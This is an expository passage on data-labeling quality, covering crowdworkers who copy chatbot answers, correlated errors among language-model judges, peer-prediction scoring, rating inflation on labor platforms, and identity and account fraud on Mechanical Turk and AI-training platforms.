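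Meanwhile, the agreement statistics improve. Average agreement across the ten possible pairs of workers rises from 68 to 78 percent, and kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.55. All five workers give the same answer on 52 percent of items, up from 33 percent. A buyer who judged the vendor by agreement would think the work had improved.

Dawid and Skene's method makes this worse. It starts from the majority vote, which is the chatbot's answer, so the three workers who pasted that answer appear to be perfect. The method estimates the other two workers' accuracy at 68 percent because that is how often they match the chatbot, although they are right 80 percent of the time. It then gives all the weight to the three who pasted, and further passes change nothing. A requester who used these estimates to decide whom to drop would drop the two workers who labeled the items themselves.

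Workers' labels can converge on a language model's suggestions even when the workers don't hand the whole task over to it. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to mark themes in quotations from community conversations, mostly about vaccines and COVID-19 in New York. Five people labeled each quotation. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by a language model, which they could accept or ignore. All five people chose 8 percent of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 38 percent when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

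The suggestions didn't save any time, but they made GPT-4 look much better when the researchers used a majority of the workers' labels as the answer key. Its F1 score, which combines how many correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. One theme, about people who based their decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19. The workers still passed simple tests of understanding about as often as before, so those tests didn't reveal the effect on their labels.

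These were subjective themes with no independent answer key, and some of the suggestions may have been better than what people would have chosen unaided. But five people who have seen the same suggestion no longer provide five separate opinions. One precaution is to show the suggestion later. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labeling text in several languages, annotators saw the model's answer only after recording their own, and an expert then reviewed the items on which they differed.

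Having different chatbots label the same item helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. If the models had made errors independently, their majority answer would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72 percent of the time, barely more often than the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of items, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

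Kohli summarized the loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here, r is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. For the nine models, r was 0.39, which gives 2.2 independent votes. For the five workers above, three of whom pasted the same answer, r is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.3. If r stayed at 0.39, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6.

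Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent on this dataset, lower than the plain majority vote, and its best result on any of four datasets closed about a tenth of the gap. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three of those datasets. That comparison somewhat favors the people, because the answer key came from the same crowd, but it also suggests that human workers were never fully independent.

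Other tests of language models have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of benchmark questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. Two models it tested, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed. If workers move to better chatbots, their labels may become more accurate while their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the labels are correct.

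Some researchers try to estimate the dependence between labelers. Earlier crowdsourcing methods accounted for clusters of workers, such as people recruited by the same organization. Language models don't divide into neat clusters, because their training data, designs and prompts overlap in many ways, so *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the connections between pairs of judges directly. Even with this kind of correction, a requester can't tell from the labels alone whether three workers who always give the same answer copied it or all happen to be right. The requester needs outside evidence, such as a few gold questions or a sample of the chatbot's own answers.

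### Paying workers for matching one another

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest effort when nobody knows the right answers. It pays or scores workers by how well their answers predict those of other workers. Paying for simple agreement would encourage everyone to click the most common answer, so a common version subtracts the agreement that would happen anyway. A worker gets a bonus for giving the same answer as another worker to the same question, and a penalty if their answer matches the other worker's answer to a different question. For someone who always clicks "no", the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average.

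If two honest workers are each 80 percent accurate and half the pictures show a dog, they agree on the same question 68 percent of the time and on different questions 50 percent of the time. Their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both instead paste answers from the same chatbot without looking at the pictures, they always agree on the same question. Their average score rises to 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the scheme pays them almost three times as much.

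In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) fixed this by having the requester ask a chatbot the same questions. The software then compares only questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Two workers who copied the chatbot match on both questions, so their bonus and penalty cancel, leaving a score of zero. Honest workers still score about 0.12 in the dog example, because they agree with each other on some of the pictures the chatbot got wrong.

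To test this on real data, the researchers replaced some of the workers in existing datasets with simulated cheats, including ones who copied GPT-4. They then measured how often a randomly chosen honest worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. For data in which people compared two chatbot answers, this happened 85 percent of the time with the new score, 70 percent with the older version, which doesn't use the requester's chatbot, 68 percent with Dawid and Skene's method and 65 percent with simple agreement. For comments that workers had rated for toxicity, the gap between the new score and the older version was smaller, at 91 percent to 89.

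The method works best when the requester happens to use the same model as the workers. With a different model, much of the workers' shared error can remain. The simulated cheats also copied every answer. Workers who combine their own judgment with a model's answers are harder to catch, and the researchers concluded that detecting every such strategy might require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth.

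### Disagreement that is not a mistake

All of these methods treat a minority answer as evidence of error. That is usually reasonable when workers are asked whether a picture shows a dog. But suppose six out of ten people think a chatbot's reply is rude. A majority vote gives that reply the same label as one that all ten found rude, so a model trained on the labels can't learn the difference. If the same four people keep finding such replies acceptable, Dawid and Skene's method also lowers its estimate of their reliability and gives their answers less weight on other items.

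*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews work by researchers who have argued that a single majority label throws away meaningful information. These researchers keep the whole distribution of answers, or ask annotators how confident they are or what their second choice would be. Developers can train a model directly on the distribution, so that it learns to predict, for example, a 60 percent chance that someone will find a reply rude.

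Keeping conflicting labels can help even when there is a right answer. Sheng and colleagues compared majority labels with a method that gave the classifier both labels for a disputed item, each with a weight. The weighted method always did at least as well and usually did better when workers were 60 percent accurate, but it had no advantage when they were 80 percent accurate. So a requester loses little by saving every label with the worker who gave it, and can decide later whether a split came from careless work, unclear guidelines or a real difference of opinion, which isn't possible with the majority label alone.

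### Errors left in published datasets

Many errors have remained in datasets that researchers treat as answer keys, even after several workers labeled each item. Several Mechanical Turk workers voted on each picture in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that became a standard test for image recognition. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for mistakes in ImageNet and nine other widely used test sets. They used software to flag items where a trained model confidently predicted a different label from the published one. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item that the researchers chose to check, and about half of those labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 percent across the ten test sets, and at least 6 percent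 for ImageNet's validation set.

These are minimum figures, since nobody reviewed labels the software had not flagged. The review was itself decided by majority vote, so it could have missed errors caused by a misconception common among workers.

Later audits have examined tests for language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and estimated that 6.5 percent of all its questions contained errors. Among the virology questions they checked, 57 percent did. MMLU's questions came from existing exams and study materials, so their errors have different causes from ImageNet's, but they distort results in the same way. If 3.3 percent of a test's answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 96.7 percent, and a model that has learned to repeat the mistakes will score higher.

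## Approval rates and ratings that stop telling workers apart

Requesters pay for gold questions and repeated labels on every job. A worker's record with earlier requesters costs nothing extra and covers far more work than any quiz could, but using it means trusting strangers to have judged that work honestly.

On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate was the share of their past submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters could exclude workers whose rate was below a chosen threshold or whose history was too short for the rate to mean much. Academic researchers typically required a rate of at least 95 percent and at least 100 completed tasks.

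Early evidence supported this kind of screening. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes two experiments that Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti published in 2014. The first compared workers with approval rates above and below 95 percent on short personality questionnaires and a classic experiment on how an arbitrary number sways people's estimates. Two thirds of each group also got attention checks. One check showed a picture of six people and asked how many there were, but the long block of text before the question included an instruction to type 7. In the high-approval group, 97 percent passed the checks, compared with 66 percent in the low-approval group. High-approval workers gave consistent answers with or without the checks, while low-approval workers matched them only after the researchers excluded those who failed.

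In the second experiment, every worker had an approval rate of at least 95 percent, and those with more than 500 completed tasks gave more consistent answers than those with fewer than 100. The resulting advice was to require a 95 percent approval rate and 500 completed tasks, and to skip attention checks.

In 2014, requesters could still learn something about a worker from a rejection. The experiments by Peer and colleagues are weaker evidence about labeling, because they took about ten minutes and consisted mostly of survey questions. Peer and colleagues also warned that approval rates might not stay useful as the workers and tasks changed.

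### Ratings that rose faster than satisfaction

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an unusually long record of ratings from a large online labor market where employers hire people remotely for programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer rates the worker from one to five stars on six criteria, such as skills and communication, and can add a written comment. The share of contracts with a perfect five stars rose from 33 percent at the start of 2007 to 85 percent by May 2016. (The paper's introduction says this rise took six years, but the data span more than nine.) The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85. Ratings also rose on four other sites, including a home-sharing platform and a rival labor market.

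Ratings can rise for good reasons, such as weak workers leaving or the site getting better at matching people to jobs. Reputation inflation is the part of a rise that comes from raters lowering their standards. To isolate it, the researchers needed a second measure of the same employers' satisfaction, taken where they had less reason to be kind.

In April 2013, the site introduced private feedback that neither the worker nor other employers could see, according to Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*. It first asked employers whether they would hire the worker again. From June 2014, it asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the worker.

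In private, about 15 percent of employers answered the first question with "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4 percent publicly gave the worker four stars or more. Hardly anyone gave a very positive private answer and a bad public rating. Between June 2014 and February 2015, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly, so better work is unlikely to explain the rise.

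The private scores covered too short a period to explain a decade of rising ratings, so Filippas and colleagues used the written comments. They trained a program to predict star ratings from comments written in a short early period, then applied it to later comments. If an employer in 2015 gave five stars with a comment that would have accompanied four in the early years, the extra star counts as inflation. Over the whole period, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. Greater satisfaction therefore accounts for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and the other 0.61, about 68 percent, is inflation. Ratings also rose among comments that used the same phrase. Employers who called the work "terrible," for example, gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

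This estimate assumes that the meaning of written comments changed less than the meaning of star ratings. If employers also became more effusive in writing, the true share due to inflation is higher than estimated, as the researchers point out. But if later comments were shorter and blander, the program would have predicted middling ratings from delighted employers, making the estimate too high. The researchers got similar results with other training periods and algorithms, and comparing identical phrases partly guards against this problem.

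The figure varies between versions of the paper. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards. Filippas and colleagues (2019) put it at more than 50 percent, and the calculation above comes from the 2020 manuscript. The published version, Filippas and colleagues (2022) in *Marketing Science*, is preferable. Its abstract attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation without giving a percentage.

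Inflated ratings make it harder for the next employer to tell good workers from weak ones. Suppose a good worker satisfies 95 percent of employers and a weak one satisfies 70 percent. If employers rate honestly, 36 percent of good workers will have a perfect record after 20 jobs, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 weak workers. If nine out of ten dissatisfied employers give five stars anyway, 90 percent of good workers will have a perfect record, but so will 54 percent of weak ones.

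### Why employers give ratings they don't mean

Neither side on the site saw the other's rating before leaving its own, so a worker couldn't answer a bad rating with another. But the worker could still complain or refuse to help later, and an employer might not want to hurt someone's chances of getting their next job. Filippas and colleagues based their model on these reasons to avoid giving bad ratings.

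In the model, workers are either good or poor, and each job turns out well or badly. After a good result the employer always leaves a good rating. After a bad one the employer weighs two things. Telling the truth has some benefit, b. It also costs the worker Δw, the difference in pay on the next job between someone with a good rating and someone with a bad one. The employer feels a fraction c of that loss, whether as guilt or as trouble from the worker, and leaves a false good rating if:

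c × Δw ≥ b

How much a bad rating costs depends on what future employers infer from it. Let θ be the share of good workers, q_H and q_L the chances that a good and a poor worker do a job well, k the chance that a randomly chosen worker does it badly, and p the share of employers who report bad results honestly. Then:

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

Suppose half the workers are good, and good workers succeed at 80 percent of jobs while poor ones succeed at 20 percent. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good rating has a 68 percent chance of doing the next job well, and one with a bad rating has a 32 percent chance. Pay follows these expectations, so a bad rating lowers the worker's pay by 0.36 of the value of a successful job. If almost every employer lies by rating failed work as good, a good rating gives no information about the worker, whose chance of success is then 50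 percent. The chance after a bad rating is still 32 percent because no employer gives one falsely, so the penalty falls to 0.18. With b set at 0.1, an employer lies if c is at least 0.28 when the others are honest, but only if c is at least 0.56 when almost all of them lie.

In this model, employers are less tempted to lie as more of them do it. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation for why ratings kept rising, which is that any given score becomes more damaging as the average climbs. That explanation is plausible on a five-star scale, where four stars can change from praise to a warning, but the basic model has only two ratings. The model does explain how a market can drift away from honesty. If most employers start out truthful, ratings rise quickly at first and then level off as the market settles.

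The model's assumption that satisfied employers report honestly fits the data well. More than 95 percent of those who answered "definitely yes" to rehiring gave a public rating in the top quarter-star. Two other assumptions are less realistic: employers see only a worker's latest rating, and they know how often other employers lie. On the actual site, employers could read a worker's whole history, and it's hard to see how they would have known the rate of lying.

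The central premise is that employers soften their ratings because of the consequences of a bad one. The site tested this by accident in March 2015, when it began showing each worker's average private score on their profile. According to slides by Filippas and colleagues, it did so because it had found the private scores more informative than the public ones and believed it had solved the problem. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell who had given a low one.

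The private scores began rising immediately despite that precaution against retaliation, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to harm a worker even anonymously. They also suggest that workers may have told employers the score now counted and pressed for a high one.

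The effect was small at first. The gap between the actual private score and the one predicted from comments widened by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. In the researchers' preferred analysis, it jumped by about 0.07 points and then grew by another 0.01 each month. Filippas and colleagues projected in 2019 that the average score would reach the maximum about seven years after the change if the trend continued. That projection assumes a constant rate of increase, whereas inflation slows over time in their own model. The study also had no similar site that kept its private scores private for comparison, so its conclusion depends on the comments being a fair guide to what employers thought.

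The model predicts less inflation where a bad rating hurts nobody the rater has dealt with. Ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp fit this prediction, since they are more spread out. But on one wine-rating platform, where a low score also hurts nobody the rater has dealt with, the average score rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while scores predicted from the written reviews barely moved. Habit may partly explain this. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of one platform's reviewers, found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings before the community had socialized them.

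### Requesters who almost never reject

Mechanical Turk had no stars to inflate, and approval rates lost their value there mainly because so few requesters rejected anything.

The best figures come from CloudResearch, a company whose software academics have used to run studies on Mechanical Turk. Litman and Robinson, who both work there, reported in 2020 that 49 percent of researchers on the service had never rejected a submission and another 38 percent had rejected less than 1 percent. Across 40 million submissions, the rejection rate was 0.5 percent. Research on survey quality typically finds a much higher share of poor responses, 8 to 12 percent.

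Researchers had understandable reasons to approve nearly everything. Rejecting a submission meant refusing to pay for it, which many university ethics boards forbid, just as they do for student volunteers. Judging quality takes time, there is no agreed standard for it, and a strict requester will sometimes refuse to pay a person who tried. It was easier to do nothing, because the system approved the work after 30 days. Rejecting bad work also mostly helped other requesters, who would see the worker's lower approval rate and avoid that worker.

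These were social scientists, and companies buying labels may have behaved differently. Workers such as Kauffman complained about mass rejections, not leniency. Both problems could exist at once, because a careless worker could complete dozens of surveys without a rejection while a careful one had a week's work rejected by a single requester with a faulty answer key.

Suppose 10 percent of submissions are poor, requesters reject 0.5 percent of all submissions, and every rejected submission is poor. Then requesters reject one poor submission in 20, and a worker who submits only poor work averages a 95 percent approval rate, which is the usual cutoff. The table shows how many workers of three kinds would qualify if each poor submission has the same one-in-20 chance of rejection.

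| Share of the worker's submissions that are poor | Has at least 95% approval after 100 tasks | Has at least 99% after 100 tasks | Has at least 99% after 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 4% | almost none |
| Half | 96% | 28% | 1% |
| One in ten | almost all | 91% | 96% |

Most workers who never do a decent job pass the standard screen. Their actual odds of passing were probably higher, since workers could learn which requesters rejected work and avoid them.

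A stricter cutoff does much better in the table, and Matherly (2019) offers some direct support for it. Matherly collected data from 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers in five studies and found a positivity bias in how requesters evaluated them, which made workers hard to tell apart except at the very top of the approval scale and by status markers. Matherly advised researchers to require a 99 percent approval rate instead of 95 percent.

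That leaves very little room for undeserved rejections. A careful worker with 1,000 submissions who loses 20 of them to one requester's mistake drops to 98 percent. The old cutoff would still have admitted this worker, but the new one shuts them out until about 1,000 more submissions have gone through without a rejection. The stricter rule also shrinks the pool. Researchers recruiting for the study described below found fewer than 3,500 people on all of Mechanical Turk with 99 percent approval and at least 1,000 completed tasks.

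### Lists of vetted workers

CloudResearch responded by keeping its own records on workers. From 2018 it let researchers put a worker on an exclusion list, which barred that person from the researcher's future studies without affecting their pay or approval rate. CloudResearch noted when several researchers excluded the same person. It also gave workers surveys containing many quality checks, drawn from a large library so that nobody saw the same ones repeatedly. It looked for technical warning signs too, such as software that fills in answers automatically, one device attempting a survey twice, or people abroad posing as US residents, a problem researchers had noticed on a large scale in 2018. By the time of the study, it had sorted about 165,000 workers into roughly 100,000 approved and 65,000 blocked.

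This avoids the main obstacle to honest ratings on Mechanical Turk, because a researcher can flag bad work and still pay for it. In the terms of the model above, the rater feels less of the harm, but a blocked worker still loses access to other researchers' studies and has no rejected submission to dispute.

A team that included several CloudResearch employees tested the lists in a preregistered study, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They recruited 300 workers from the approved list, 300 from the blocked list and a standard sample of 300 with at least a 95 percent approval rate and 100 completed tasks. Everyone took the same survey, which paid $1.25 for about 12 minutes.

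| Measure | Approved list | Standard sample | Blocked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Commonsense reasoning questions answered correctly, out of 3 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soda | 3% | 19% | 36% |
| Admitted looking up answers when asked not to | 3% | 15% | 26% |

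One person offered $780,000 for the soda. The researchers also repeated some well-known psychology experiments. In one, people say whether Chicago's population is above or below a given number and then estimate the population. Those who see a high number usually give higher estimates. The effect appeared among the approved workers and in the standard sample, but not among the blocked workers.

The standard sample shows how much less reliable the approval rate had become as a sign of attentive work. Only 72 percent of the sample passed all four attention checks, whereas 97 percent of Peer and colleagues' high-approval workers had passed theirs, although the checks differed. Kay later found that workers with good approval records did no better on his screens, which is consistent with this decline.

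CloudResearch sells access to its approved list, so its employees had an interest in the result. They made the data and materials public, though, and the differences are large. The company had also vetted workers partly with attention checks and similar questions, then judged the lists partly by how workers did on more of them, so a worker who is good at surveys would do well both times. The psychology experiments are a better test in this respect, because they compare the answers of groups who saw different versions of a question rather than scoring individual workers. None of the measures involved labeling data for AI.

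A list that divides workers into two groups will shut out some who would have done the job properly. Not everyone on the blocked list was a bot or a cheat. Blocked workers passed three of the four attention checks on average, and 84 percent gave an acceptable answer when asked whether the moon ever needs a haircut.

### Giving requesters a stake in honest ratings

The remedies so far mostly try to make a bad rating less unpleasant to give. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad et al., 2016) instead presents a rating system for crowdsourcing sites in which an inflated rating has consequences for the person who gave it. Workers whom a requester has rated highly get the first chance at that requester's next tasks, so a requester who gives a poor worker top marks out of kindness is likely to get the same worker again. Workers also rate requesters, and tasks from those they rate highly appear first in their own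 list. In field experiments, both sides' ratings were closer to their private opinions than under a conventional system.

In the model's terms, Boomerang raises b, the benefit of telling the truth, and raises it more for requesters who come back often. A company that posts new pictures every week has good reason to rate carefully, but a graduate student running a single survey will never meet the worker again and still loses nothing by rating generously.

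## Workers who are not who they say they are

Approval rates and places on vetted lists belong to accounts, and an account's owner isn't always the person doing the work. This is a problem when a task depends on who the worker is, as when a survey needs answers from American voters or a developer is paying for a doctor's judgment. It matters less for tasks such as spotting a dog in a photograph, which someone in Kenya can do as well as someone in the United States.

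Workers misrepresent themselves in four main ways:

- False location: a worker abroad takes a job limited to, say, US residents, often through a service that makes the connection appear to come from somewhere else.
- Several accounts: one person answers the same item more than once under different names. Majority voting then fails in the same way as when three of five workers paste from one chatbot.
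- Rented or sold accounts: a real person passes the platform's checks, then lets someone else work under that name for a fee or a share of the pay.
- False credentials: a worker claims a degree, license or job history that they don't have.

These often overlap. If a chemist in Canada rents an account to someone in Kenya, the location is false and the credential may be too.

### The 2018 scare on Mechanical Turk

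In August 2018, a graduate student named Max Hui Bai asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else had noticed a drop in data quality on Mechanical Turk, and many had. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) describes reports of nonsensical written answers and of well-established experiments that gave strange results. According to TurkPrime (2018), now called CloudResearch, the discussion began on 7 August, and the third reply suggested "maybe a machine?" The main evidence for bots was that most of the bad responses came from the same map coordinates, as if one program were running many accounts.

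The political scientist Timothy Ryan found more evidence of this kind in a survey about political advertising he ran with Yanna Krupnikov that July. *Data contamination on MTurk* (Ryan, 2018) reports that nearly 70 of the 1,097 responses shared coordinates in Buffalo, New York. Of these, 47 gave their age as 30, and 46 of the 47 said they were men. About two thirds of the 47 answered a request for comments with "good". Some entered identical answers about their breakfast at the same moment. One respondent mentioned that a fictional candidate had resigned, a detail from a version of the campaign video the respondent had not been assigned. Ryan concluded that a person using software was filling in many of the surveys, and that at least 9.38 percent of the responses were fraudulent.

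The researchers Sean Dennis, Brian Goodson and Chris Pearson soon proposed instead that people abroad were taking surveys meant for Americans and hiding their location behind rented servers in the United States. Everyone who connects through the same data center can appear at the same coordinates, which would explain clusters like the one in Buffalo.

In *After the Bot Scare*, a study for CloudResearch, Moss and Litman tested whether suspicious workers were people or programs. They invited 560 workers who had submitted more than 80 percent of their work through known data centers, and more than 140 took part. All of them passed a standard test for telling people from programs, and none filled in a hidden form that only a program would have detected. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 89 percent called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English, while 95 percent of a comparison group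 called it an eggplant. Most also failed a test of basic English that nearly everyone in the comparison group passed. CloudResearch sells tools for blocking such workers, so it had a financial interest in the result.

### What the location records showed

Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*. They checked respondents' internet addresses from 38 surveys, conducted from 2013 to 2018 and limited to US workers, against a commercial database that flags location-masking services. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20 percent of respondents were masking their location or connecting from abroad. The share had passed 15 percent in April 2015, so the problem was at least three years old when researchers noticed it.

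Some of the people abroad had not masked their location, perhaps because they forgot. About 18 percent of these were in Venezuela, where inflation was heading toward 1 million percent, and 12 percent were in India. CloudResearch's vegetable test suggests that the masked group was in India, though Kennedy and colleagues put the share who said "brinjal" at a little over half, not 89 percent, and don't explain the difference. Amazon asked people who signed up as US residents for bank and tax details, but someone in the United States could still open an account for a relative or sell one.

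The researchers also ran two new surveys, in August and September 2018, to see how these respondents affected the data. They counted a set of answers as low quality if it failed any of five checks, such as whether the person's stated age matched their year of birth.

| Measure | Not flagged | Location masked | Openly abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality answers, August | 2.8% | 23.9% | 32.0% |
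| Low-quality answers, September | 8.6% | 48.2% | 31.9% |
| Passed both attention checks, September | 58.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% |

In the August survey, respondents with masked locations spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, compared with 30 seconds for unflagged respondents. The extra time suggests that many were looking up the answers, though they still got fewer right. Political views usually track party membership closely in the United States, but the correlation was 0.45 among respondents with masked locations, compared with 0.86 among unflagged respondents.

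A suspicious location is still a poor measure of quality. Blocking all 96 respondents with suspicious locations in the August survey would have removed 25 of the 39 low-quality answer sets, along with 71 that passed every check. A requester who wants American opinions should probably exclude those 71 anyway, but one who wants pictures labeled would lose many decent workers. Attention checks were also a poor test of location. In September, keeping only the people who passed both checks reduced the share with suspicious addresses from 26.9 to 17.3 percent.

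Kennedy and colleagues found little sign of bots in either survey. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2020), Ryan also attributed much of the fraud to people outside the United States. But false location doesn't explain how the respondent in his study knew about the candidate's resignation. That person may have learned of it through a second account or from another worker. The connection and timing records that Kennedy and colleagues examined suggest that many people were involved, rather than a few with many accounts each.

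### How much of the data looked untrustworthy

On 17 August 2018, another team of political scientists posted a survey for US workers with approval rates of at least 95 percent. They judged about 25 percent of the 2,000 responses potentially untrustworthy. They flagged responses that came from abroad, from a blacklisted internet address or from an address that appeared more than once. They also flagged responses from people who reported two or more unusual traits, such as having an artificial limb or a gang member in the family. The address tests flagged about 20 percent of responses and the unusual traits about 6 percent, with some overlap.

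Innocent people can also show these signs. A couple sharing a home connection would have looked like one person with two accounts. Kennedy and colleagues found that the blacklist behind this estimate blocked some ordinary customers of Comcast and AT&T. Its results also differed from those of their own database for 66 of the 576 people in their August survey.

When the team repeated the exercise in July 2020 with 409 workers, the total was 27 percent. Suspicious addresses had fallen to about 10 percent of responses, while the share of people claiming two or more unusual traits had risen from 6 to 21 percent. A fifth of the sample claimed to use an artificial limb. Those people may have been joking or clicking "yes" without reading, neither of which is an identity problem.

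In 2019, Amazon began requiring official identification from US workers, monitoring their devices and shutting down sites where people traded accounts. That may be why fewer addresses looked suspicious, though workers may also have found better ways to disguise them. When the 2020 survey asked for the date, 17 percent wrote the day before the month, which is unusual in the United States except perhaps among immigrants. Including them and the people who wrote something other than a date raised the total to about 35 percent.

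Location checks flag very few people on some newer platforms. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used the same database as Kennedy and colleagues to check respondents recruited through Prolific. The database flagged one of about 1,800 people in the United States and three of about 1,800 in the United Kingdom. That is encouraging, but the database can flag only the masking services it lists.

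### One survey, from 529 responses to 14

Low-quality responses and false identities are easy to confuse. In March 2020, for example, a doctoral student posted a 45-minute survey for a study of suicidal thoughts, limited to US workers with approval rates above 95 percent. The student paid Amazon extra to restrict it to English speakers aged 18 to 25, and received 529 responses within 90 minutes. The university's ethics board had ruled out collecting identifying information, so nobody could check IP addresses.

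| Reason for exclusion | Excluded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Not aged 18 to 24 | 189 | 340 |
| Did not meet the language requirement | 4 | 336 |
| Twice failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 | 200 |
| Did not finish | 60 | 140 |
| Failed an attention check | 16 | 124 |
| Finished in under 20 minutes | 47 | 77 |
| Gave nonsensical, contradictory or copied written answers | 63 | 14 |

The student's 2022 article concluded that at best 14 people, or 2.6 percent, had given valid data. The other 515 were not necessarily bots or impostors, since 71 of them were 25 years old, which Amazon's filter allowed and the study didn't, and people abandon long surveys for many reasons. The better evidence of misrepresentation is that 118 people gave ages outside the range the student had paid for, so either their Amazon profiles or their answers were false. Several self-descriptions also used the same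 phrases in the same order, such as "good personality" and "get married". They could have come from one person with several accounts, or from several people copying one source.

*Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) incorrectly cites the 2.6 percent as the share of people who met the eligibility criteria. The actual share was 64 percent. For their own study on Mechanical Turk, the paper's researchers required workers to have approval rates above 95 percent and 1,000 completed tasks, but still rejected 60 percent of submissions.

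### The trade in accounts for AI training

Survey takers on Mechanical Turk earned a dollar or two by pretending to be American, but accounts on AI-training platforms can be worth much more. Outlier, the platform where Scale AI's freelancers write and rate chatbot answers, bases pay on the customary rate in each worker's country. One seller offered an account that he said paid $35 an hour. If someone else works on such an account and keeps 40 percent, they earn $14 an hour and the owner gets $21 without working. The deal is worthwhile for anyone whose own country's rate is below $14.

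AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an investigation of this trade by a nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms. Its reporters found people on Facebook buying and selling accounts on Outlier, Prolific and other platforms, and tried the market for themselves under false names:

- As a resident of Spain, they met someone with a Kenyan phone number who started opening an Outlier account in the Spaniard's name. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't find out whether its check would have worked.
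- They paid $100 for an existing account. The seller demanded another $50 and never handed it over.
- As a Romanian account owner, they offered 40 percent of the earnings to anyone who would do the work, and spoke to six people in Kenya. One said a Canadian owner was already giving him half. Another sent images showing dates and project names from an Italian account.

This is good evidence that some people work on other people's accounts, but it doesn't show how many do. One person claimed to set up ten false accounts a day, but the reporters had no way to check. AlgorithmWatch concludes that criminal networks are taking over the management of accounts. Its main evidence is the failed sale and an invitation to join a credit card fraud. Those incidents show that criminals use the chat groups, but not that they run the trade. The article also notes that families and friends share accounts elsewhere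 in the gig economy.

When the reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work, it didn't answer directly. It said that it requires all contributors to pass identity verification, monitors behavior for signs of fraud, and investigates suspicious accounts. It does seem to catch some. A man who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student who works for the platform in Germany had noticed many more bans.

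One of the Kenyan workers said accounts get suspended for poor work. If he is right, quality checks remove the least capable hidden workers and leave the best. The developer then gets decent answers from workers it knows nothing about, who have to rely on the account owners to pass on their pay.

The man with the blocked accounts also offered workers for mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts. In expert work like this, the account owner's qualifications don't show whether the person using the account is qualified. When an applicant claims to be a doctor, finding the name in a public register shows only that a doctor of that name exists. A live interview tests the applicant's knowledge, but it can't show who uses the account afterwards. Gold questions written by doctors could later expose a substitute who knows no medicine, but not one who is also a doctor. Unqualified people can also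 get onto projects without false papers, as happened at Scale AI, a case covered in the next section.

### What identity checks establish

| Check | What passing it establishes | Whom it can wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and tax details | The applicant has a real person's details | People whose papers have expired or show different names |
| Location of the connection | The connection appears to come from a permitted country | Travelers, and people who mask their location for privacy |
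| One account per address or device | No other known account uses that connection or device | Families and housemates |
| Face video compared with the document | Someone who resembles the photograph was on camera | People without a suitable camera, or who look different now |

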